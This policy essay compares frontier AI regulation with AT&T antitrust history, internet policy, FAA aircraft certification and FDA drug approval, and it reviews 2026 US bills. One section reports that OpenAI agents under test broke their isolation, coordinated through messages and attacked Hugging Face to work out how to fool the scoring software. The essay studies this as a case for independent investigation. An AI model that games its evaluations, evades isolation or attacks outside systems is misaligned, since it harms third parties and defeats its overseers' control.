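For example, a local company that had invested $1 billion, spent $300 million a year on running costs and was allowed to earn 8% on its investment could collect $380 million a year. If it cut its running costs by $20 million, regulators would eventually cut its revenue by the same amount. If it invested another $100 million, its allowed profit would rise by $8 million. The company therefore had more reason to invest than to cut costs.

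The arrangement was good for research because AT&T could recover the cost from customers who had no other provider. Its laboratory, Bell Labs, had 6,000 staff in 1950 and 15,000 in 1965 (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). Its researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell, and one of them, Claude Shannon, founded information theory.

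But a monopolist has less reason to sell what it invents. Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, and managers kept it off the market because they feared people would make fewer calls. *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) adds that Finns could buy mobile phones two years before Americans, although Bell Labs had developed much of the technology.

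Regulators could inspect AT&T's accounts and set its prices, which no agency can do to a frontier AI developer. An FCC investigation in the 1930s found that AT&T controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them, but this finding did not make it easier for competitors to enter the market.

### Free patents in 1956

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, which made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment. AT&T's local companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, so other manufacturers had hardly anyone to sell to.

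The Defense Department came to AT&T's aid. Bell Labs had developed radar during the Second World War, and AT&T was running Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson told the attorney general that splitting up AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The attorney general invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do the company no real harm, and AT&T offered to license its patents.

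The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license 7,820 existing patents free of charge and later ones for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. Three years later a congressional subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit" because AT&T still had its monopoly in telephone equipment.

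Watzinger and colleagues tested whether the free patents led to more inventions. A new patent must cite the earlier ones it builds on, so they counted how often other companies cited AT&T's patents. They matched 4,533 AT&T patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners that came from the same year and field and had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. The table shows average yearly citations by other companies, calculated from the study's estimates.

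| Citations per 100 patents per year | 1949–54 | 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T's patents | 17.9 | 13.5 | −4.4 |
| Comparison patents | 18.3 | 11.9 | −6.4 |

Inventors cite a patent less as it ages, so both figures fell, but AT&T's fell by 2.0 less. Without the decree, AT&T's figure would have dropped to about 11.5, so the decree raised citations by about 17%. The second period starts in 1955 because AT&T had offered the licences in 1954 and companies could expect them.

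Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations of AT&T's patents rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. Four large companies that already had licensing arrangements with AT&T did not cite its patents more often, which makes it less likely that something other than the decree caused the rise. Citations are an imperfect measure, since patent examiners add some of them and a heavily cited invention may never reach the market.

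The increase came entirely from outside the telephone equipment business, the market the lawsuit was about. More than half of AT&T's patents were mainly useful in other industries, where AT&T did not compete. In telephones, a newcomer could use the patents but still could not sell to AT&T's local companies, which refused to connect equipment that Western Electric had not made. The journal version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), reaches the same conclusion. Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping to start the American semiconductor industry.

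### The 1984 break-up

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, accusing it of using its local networks to shut out competing long-distance companies and equipment makers. By then AT&T had a million employees, and its revenue equalled 1.7% of US GDP, a larger share than Apple's in 2020. The Defense Department again wanted a settlement, but William Baxter, who ran the antitrust division under President Reagan, refused to give way.

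AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local companies, which became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. The regional companies had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms. They could not make equipment but could now buy it from anyone, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares technologies in which AT&T had been active with similar ones in which it had not. After the break-up, patents in AT&T's fields rose by 19% relative to the others, with an uncertainty range of 7% to 31%. AT&T and its successors filed about 24% fewer patents than they would have without the break-up, but just as many important ones. People had feared the break-up would ruin Bell Labs, but measured by patents, the country gained far more inventions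 than it lost.

The FCC had spent decades trying to open these markets with rules about AT&T's conduct. Separating the local networks from AT&T did more to open them, because the networks' owners no longer had a manufacturing business to favour. Mergers later undid part of the breakup, reducing the seven regional companies to three by the end of 2006.

### From a public network to private operators

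The internet began as a government project. The Pentagon's research agency paid for its forerunner, the ARPANET, which connected its first computers in 1969. In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation began paying for a national backbone, the main long-distance links, so that universities could share supercomputers. A group of Michigan universities ran it with IBM and the telephone company MCI.

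The National Science Foundation reserved its backbone for research and education, so companies built separate networks for commercial traffic. In 1992 Congress allowed the foundation to carry commercial traffic. The foundation then paid for exchange points where private networks could connect, and in 1995 it retired the backbone. The government had funded the network while commercial demand was low and withdrew once companies were ready to take over. Frontier AI has no comparable public system to hand over, because private companies paid for the leading models themselves.

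Strict telephone rules also helped the internet, though people who cite it as a success of light regulation tend to leave this out. In 1968 the FCC ruled that customers could attach other companies' devices to AT&T's network, which later made it easier to sell modems. In 1983 it spared computer services the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid to local networks. A small internet provider could therefore reach its customers over a monopolist's wires, and the monopolist could not refuse to connect the calls.

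### Section 230 and the 1997 principles

In 1991 an online service that had not reviewed what it carried defeated a defamation suit. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, another online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because it moderated its message boards. Companies that tried to remove harmful material therefore took a bigger legal risk than those that ignored it.

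Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of something that another person posts there. A service can also remove material in good faith without becoming liable for doing so. Exceptions include federal crimes and copyright. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the protection holds even after someone has told the service about a defamatory post.

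On 1 July 1997 the Clinton administration published its principles for online commerce. It acknowledged that government had helped finance the early internet but wanted a "market-driven arena" and not "a regulated industry". President Clinton ordered federal agencies to follow the principles and encourage industry self-regulation, according to the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997). The administration still wanted the government to enforce contracts and protect intellectual property, and it kept its export controls on encryption.

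### Did light rules make America dominant?

Adam Thierer of R Street, who opposes government stakes in AI developers, has long recommended the 1997 approach for AI. Supporters of this view argue that nobody in 1997 could have written sensible rules for social networks or smartphones, which did not yet exist in their modern form. Requiring permission first would have hurt start-ups most, because they could not afford lawyers or long delays. Companies could try things, and courts could deal with fraud or injury afterwards. Amazon, Google and Facebook grew under this system, and Europe produced no internet companies of the same size.

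American internet companies grew after the US adopted light rules, but the country also had a large home market, plentiful venture capital and strong universities. The European Union gave websites weaker protection from liability in 2000, and no European company grew to rival Google. China controlled its internet tightly and shut out many foreign competitors, yet Alibaba and Tencent grew very large. Light rules probably helped American companies, but nobody can say by how much.

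Critics reply that Congress never returned to deal with the problems. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* traces how the parties came to disagree. In 2015, 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. After the 2016 election, Democrats wanted platforms to face more liability for harmful posts, while many Republicans wanted them to remove fewer posts. Congress created an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking in 2018, but broader reforms had stalled as of 2023. Lawmakers who postpone rules for AI may likewise find it harder to agree on them later.

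Voluntary co-operation has also been weak. A 2020 inspector general's report, cited by CSIS, found that many companies had signed up to a government scheme for sharing information about cyber threats, but few had shared anything useful.

The markets became concentrated too. Courts have found that Google unlawfully monopolised internet search and parts of online advertising, although the government did not bring the search case until 2020. In November 2025, however, a judge ruled that Meta had no monopoly in social networking, because TikTok and YouTube compete with it.

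### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more. Local telephone service was the standard example, because a second company would have had to run a second set of wires down every street.

Frontier AI is similar in that developers must pay to train a model before they can sell it. Suppose training costs $5 billion, and the chips and electricity to answer everyone's questions cost $20 billion a year. One developer would spend $25 billion in the first year. Three developers sharing the same customers would spend $35 billion, because each has to train its own model. The extra $10 billion would be wasted if the models were identical and never improved. But the models differ, and competition gives each developer a reason to improve its model and keep its price down.

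So far the market has room for several companies, and the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers when it excluded Anthropic. People who use different models can still message each other, whereas early telephone customers often could not call across networks. The number of companies could shrink if training costs rise as fast as Forethought expects, because few could then pay them. For now, a regulated monopoly would end competition that already exists.

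Schnitzer and Watzinger suggest that a better test for breaking up a company today is whether it controls something competitors cannot do without, and whether those competitors are ready to enter once it stops excluding them. In AI, the most likely candidates are chips, cloud computing and the apps through which people reach a model. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of the partnerships that tie OpenAI and Anthropic to Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, according to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*.

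Europe has gone further on apps. In January 2026, Meta barred other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from its WhatsApp business service, which left only its own. The ban closely resembled AT&T's refusal to connect other companies' telephones. Meta later let the assistants back for a fee. On 9 June, the European Commission ordered it to restore free access while an investigation continues, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

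### What sharing a model would involve

The 1956 decree let companies use inventions already described in public patents, so it revealed no secrets. Model weights are secret, and no court could get them back if a licensee leaked them. Applying the decree's terms unchanged to promote competition in AI would therefore create a security problem.

Equal access, which the regional telephone companies had to provide after 1984, would be safer. A developer would keep the weights on its own computers and let other companies send requests to the model on published, non-discriminatory terms. It could still block a customer who was planning a cyberattack. But it could use safety as an excuse to cut off a competitor, so someone independent would have to review refusals. Competitors could also use the model's answers to train cheaper models of their own, which would spread its abilities without its safeguards.

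Licensing worked best in industries that AT&T could not enter. Many AI start-ups build on a frontier model whose developer sells a competing product, so cheap access alone might not help them much. Regulators could stop a developer from selling, say, legal software that competes with its customers' products. That would protect the start-ups, but users would lose a product that might have been better or cheaper.

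A recent antitrust case gives courts an example of how to make a company share with its competitors. In September 2025 a judge ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and banned exclusive deals that made its search engine the default, but declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides have appealed. Search data can expose private information, but competitors cannot use it to carry out a cyberattack, as they might with a frontier AI model.

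### Paying for harm afterwards

Section 230 probably protects AI developers less than social networks. It covers material that someone else provides, whereas a chatbot's answers come from the developer's own model. People harmed by those answers therefore have a better chance of suing, but they still have to show that the developer broke a legal duty. CSIS reports that software companies have mostly resolved such disputes through licence agreements and private settlements, so courts have said little about what careful software development requires. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged the safety driver, not the company.

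Liability works best for harms that are common, easy to trace and small enough for a company to pay for. Bad medical advice from a chatbot may fit this description, but large-scale harm does not. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $2 billion, and society would gain from spending up to that much to remove the risk. A developer worth $500 billion can lose only a quarter of the total, so its own expected loss is $500 million. A purely self-interested company would spend no more than that on prevention.

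Vermeer's RAND study did not count the internet as a security or safety risk, and on that assumption it made sense to wait for harm before acting. Waiting still makes sense for many uses of AI. For the few abilities that could cause irreversible harm, someone has to be able to intervene beforehand, because even unlimited liability could not undo a deadly epidemic.

### US antitrust in 2026

Federal agencies have studied frontier developers for more than two years without bringing a major antitrust case over their models. In 2024 they divided the work, with the Justice Department responsible for the chipmaker Nvidia and the FTC for Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the ABA Journal's *Regulators set the stage for AI antitrust battles*.

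Large companies can make antitrust enforcement harder by absorbing a start-up without buying it. They hire its leaders and license its technology, so they often don't have to notify the government as they would for a merger. Nvidia did this with the chip start-up Groq in a $20 billion deal. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency was looking at such deals, but Goodwin found that neither the FTC nor the Justice Department had acted against one by the middle of the year. The head of the department's antitrust division also left in February, and an associate attorney general later took direct control of the division, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*.

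In September the debate shifted to whether developers were co-operating too much. Dario Amodei proposed that developers slow down together for safety and said some of their conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

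On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs allege an illegal agreement to improve competing products more slowly, and want an injunction and triple damages. Their evidence is press reports and public statements by executives. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

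The administration has shown little sympathy for a waiver. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reports Ferguson's personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and antitrust exemptions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar official response to what it describes as a request for a broad exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse but suggest a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

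Developers may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. US courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, such as price-fixing, and judge others by their overall effect on competition. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour would probably pass the second test. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

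Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption from antitrust law but thought official guidance could help. The Chamber is a business lobby, though it says it chose experts from across the political spectrum. Several of the experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure developers somewhat but would not stop their customers from suing.

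The FTC confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on 30 September. It concerns possible harm to consumers and unfair or deceptive conduct, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the agency would probably demand information within weeks. The investigation gives the FTC a way to get internal information from the companies, but the agency has no general power to approve a model before release.

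A law that limited how fast every developer could advance would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies could obey it without making an agreement with one another. The consumers stress in their complaint that no agency has required the alleged slowdown. One of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption for a related reason, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public and that the government should regulate them in advance.

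## Aircraft certification and drug approval: permission before release

Makers of aircraft and medicines may not sell a product until a public authority has accepted evidence of its safety, a rule known as pre-release approval. Internet companies, by contrast, launched their products first, and courts dealt with any harm later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants something similar to pre-release approval for frontier AI, and one of the three bills now before Congress would require it.

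### How an aircraft gets its certificate

A manufacturer with a new design applies to the FAA for a type certificate. The two agree on the safety rules that the design must meet, generally those in force on the date of the application. If the design has a new feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The FAA and the manufacturer also agree on how to show that the design meets each rule, whether by calculation, ground test or flight test. In one ground test, engineers bend the wings under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service.

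The FAA requires that a failure that would destroy an aircraft be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault be able to cause it. Test flights can't show this directly because nobody can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. A system that relies on one such sensor has a one in 100,000 chance of going wrong in any given hour. If the system goes wrong only when two such sensors fail in the same hour, and they fail independently, the chance is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion.

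When the FAA accepts the evidence, it issues the type certificate. The company must also obtain a production certificate by showing that its factories can build every aircraft to the same design. If a fault appears later, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive requiring owners to inspect or repair their aircraft. In an emergency it can ground the whole fleet immediately, and an airline that objects can go to court afterwards.

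The FAA has no say in which aircraft a company builds or what it charges. Until 1996, the agency had a legal duty to promote aviation. Congress removed that duty after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people, but the FAA's launch-licensing office still has a legal duty to promote spaceflight.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work, a practice called delegation. For decades, the FAA chose individual engineers at each company, and they reported to the FAA. In 2005, it introduced a system that lets large manufacturers choose and manage these employees themselves. An FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, about two in five respondents reported undue pressure.

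Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It applied to amend the 737's existing type certificate, which dated from 1967, so unchanged parts could often meet older rules. It also wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

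The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted part of the tail to push the nose down. Although the aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of the oncoming air, MCAS used only one at a time. The first version worked only in high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If the sensor kept giving a false reading, MCAS would push the nose down again each time the pilots corrected it.

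Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 had asked the FAA officials responsible for pilot training to leave MCAS out of the manual. When he learned that the system had been extended, he did not tell them, and they agreed to leave MCAS out. Some FAA test staff knew about the extension, but the agency's engineers did not review the extended system in detail until after the first crash. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not report this to the FAA.

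On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. That December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. China grounded the type the next day. The FAA was one of the last major regulators to do so, on 13 March. US passenger flights on the MAX resumed in December 2020.

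The FAA had the power to stop the Boeing 737 MAX before the first crash but lacked the information, and when it had much of that information after the crash, it hesitated to act.

Congress dealt mainly with the first failure. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, manufacturers face fines if they hide safety-critical information, including details of systems that can steer an aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the company employees who check designs on its behalf, and assign its own specialists to advise them. The agency may not delegate work on a new critical feature until it has reviewed the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

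Boeing still had manufacturing problems after the rules on design improved. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. In response, the FAA capped MAX production.

An AI regulator would probably have to delegate work to developers' employees from the start, since most of the experts work for the companies. The 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator should choose these employees itself and let them report to it without going through their managers. It would also need to know about changes made after testing. The version of MCAS that Boeing first described to the FAA was much weaker than the one that crashed two aircraft, and a developer can just as easily give a model new tools or further training after it has been evaluated.

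### Why crash investigators cannot punish

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), not the FAA, determines what caused a crash. The board began work in 1967 and became fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975. It can demand documents, question witnesses and examine wreckage, but it cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. It publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, often to the FAA. The law also bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. Pilots and mechanics have more reason to be frank with someone who cannot punish them, and an investigator outside the FAA can say that the FAA made a mistake.

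AI has no such board. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they had been looking for ways to fool the scoring software. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that software worked.

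The terms of the inquiry were very different from those of a crash investigation.

| | NTSB | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Legal power to demand evidence | OpenAI's invitation |
| Scope | Set by the board | Dates set by OpenAI; its planned fixes excluded |
| Time | Often a year or more | Six days on site |
| Publication | The board decides | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
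| Funding | Congress | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use |

METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. OpenAI also shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited the three investigators back to fill gaps. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable.

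METR said in a footnote that it was conscious its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its findings, but crash investigators do not have to worry about whether they will be invited back. A reader in a forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", required by law if companies would not grant it.

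METR has since asked for independent investigations that go further. These would try to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Congress could create a board with the power to demand this evidence whether or not it also required licences for models.

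### Drug approval

Engineers can predict much of an aircraft's behavior from its parts, but biologists often cannot predict what a new chemical will do inside a human body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore relies on experiments, which the company must carry out.

Two disasters led to that burden of proof. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, without testing the mixture for toxicity. More than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not object in time.

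In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the US. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug, and to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe.

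A company now starts by testing a drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before it gives the drug to a person, it must send the FDA its results and its plan for the trial, and the FDA has 30 days to stop the trial. The first phase usually involves 20 to 100 people and mainly tests safety and dosage. The second tests the drug on up to several hundred patients, and the third on several hundred to several thousand. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

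Even large trials miss some dangers. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Millions of people had taken it by 2004, when its maker withdrew it after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Strict approval also delays good drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Critics answered that the decline had started earlier and had also occurred in other countries, so it is uncertain how much of it the law caused.

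### An FDA for AI?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered whether this system could work for frontier models in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a licence that depends at least partly on the results. They doubted that governments could simply copy it, for four reasons:

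- It is hard to say what the product is. A drug is one molecule at a stated dose, but a developer may offer one model in several versions, and other companies build products on top of it.
- Nobody has a full list of the possible harms, let alone their probabilities, so it is hard to decide what a trial should measure.
- The harm can spread. A drug mostly endangers the person who takes it, while a model can help one user to injure thousands of others.
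- Responsibility is divided among developers, cloud providers, the companies that adapt models and the people who use them.

Approval therefore works best when regulators can define the product, test for the harms that matter and hold one company responsible. Carpenter and Ezell thought that governments could get closer to those conditions by learning from lighter regulation and improving the tests. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites them, is more favourable to approval but also lists work to do before applying it to frontier models. It notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Unlike frontier models, each of these devices has a stated purpose, such as spotting a tumour on a scan, which gives testers something definite to measure.

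### Amodei's proposal

In 2023, OpenAI called for licensing powerful models. The idea then lost support, and the state laws that passed mostly require companies to publish safety frameworks, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts.

Amodei revived it in June 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that requiring openness was enough while the risks were vague, but that models like Mythos have made them concrete. It compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks:

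- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control over AI systems;
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. The testers could work for a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic's accompanying framework would tie fines to a company's global revenue and raise them for repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

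OpenAI's own plan, published eight days earlier, would give evaluators no power to block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, sees this as the sharpest difference between the two plans. It also warns that most of the institutions and definitions OpenAI's plan relies on do not exist yet. Demis Hassabis's alternative would begin with an industry body instead of a government agency.

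In the same essay, Amodei complains that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the US or Europe, and predicts that AI will produce more drug candidates than the FDA can handle. He wants faster approval for medicines and new controls on the models that help discover them. These positions are compatible, but the same complaint could apply to an AI regulator whose procedures were too slow for the models it had to test.

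### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill was much more cautious about government power than the June essay. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

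The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, but in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk need only be "foreseeable and material". A steadily growing danger could meet that definition long before anyone could call it imminent. In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a Chinese commentary on the draft, 陈 (2026) adds that no publicly known AI safety incident has been serious enough to reach the draft's threshold.

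Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the outside evaluators. It would have to consider how a ban might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not direct the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and the draft would override some state laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. A month earlier, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and many other organisations had written to Senate leaders to ask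 for binding government standards and room for stronger state laws.

Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, escaped models and automated research. Anthropic had reason to fear officials, since in 2026 one department had barred it from military work and another had forced it to switch off its best models. Even so, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic called the section on state laws "not precise enough" and has said it will rewrite it. Its spokesperson defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

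The draft resembles the US law on dietary supplements more than it resembles aircraft or drug regulation. A 1994 act lets companies sell most supplements without approval. In court, the government must prove that a product is unsafe, and the judge does not defer to the FDA. The FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant in slimming pills, in 1997. By the time it banned ephedra in 2004, it had reports of more than 150 deaths. Litigation continued for another two years. Even that law lets the health secretary act faster in an emergency by declaring an imminent hazard and holding the hearing afterwards.

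Congress could let the Commerce Department suspend an AI model immediately for a few weeks and require a court's approval for any longer suspension. This would protect the public without waiting for a court to rule, while still giving the developer a fair hearing as a safeguard against arbitrary decisions by officials.

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress failed on social media by letting companies regulate themselves. The bill would require approval before release, which makes it the closest of the current proposals to drug regulation. The table compares it with Anthropic's draft and the two other main bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them.

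| Proposal | Who tests the model | How the government can stop it | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce must persuade a court | Overrides some |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Can block a dangerous model | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Release needs approval | Keeps stronger ones |
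| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Can block release or order an emergency halt | Keeps stronger ones |

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. In August, ARI (2026) complained that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A licensing law could at least require officials to publish their criteria and explain refusals, which might help developers as well as the public.

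### What a test can prove about a model

An aircraft certificate is convincing because engineers know most of the ways an aircraft can fail. AI developers cannot calculate a model's safety from the failure rates of its parts, so they have to test the whole model and count failures.

Suppose testers send a model a million requests for help with a cyberattack, and it refuses them all. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident only that it would comply with fewer than about three such requests in a million. If criminals sent it ten million requests, as many as 30 could succeed. This assumes that criminals ask in the same ways as the testers, but real attackers look for a method nobody has tested. A second safeguard also helps less than a second sensor on an aircraft, because a trick that works on one AI system often works on another.

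Aircraft certification also takes too long to suit frontier AI. Boeing applied to amend the 737's certificate in January 2012 and received the amendment in March 2017. Amodei points out that in the four years to June 2026, AI models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies. A five-year review would be useless for a product that changes this quickly, and even a review of a few months would cover much of a model's commercial life.

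Regulators could shorten the process by reviewing changes separately. Since 2022, US law has let makers of AI medical devices get a plan of future changes approved in advance, so they don't need a new application for each one. An AI developer might likewise agree with the regulator in advance that updates such as a change in the model's writing style need only a quick check, while a new ability to find security holes would trigger a full review.

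AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test inside OpenAI, so approval before sale would have come too late to prevent the attack. Drug regulation is a better guide here than aircraft certification, because the FDA's control starts before anyone takes a drug. The SAFE AI Act would similarly have evaluators test a model before its developer uses it internally, according to Hashim and colleagues, but most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

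### Which models to cover

The FAA has rules for every aircraft design, from gliders to airliners. An AI regulator could not examine every model, so most proposals first select models by the amount of computing used to train them. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the same threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at 10^25 and covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

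Training compute is now a weak guide to what a model can do. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A rule that applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would therefore have missed some of the models it was meant to cover.

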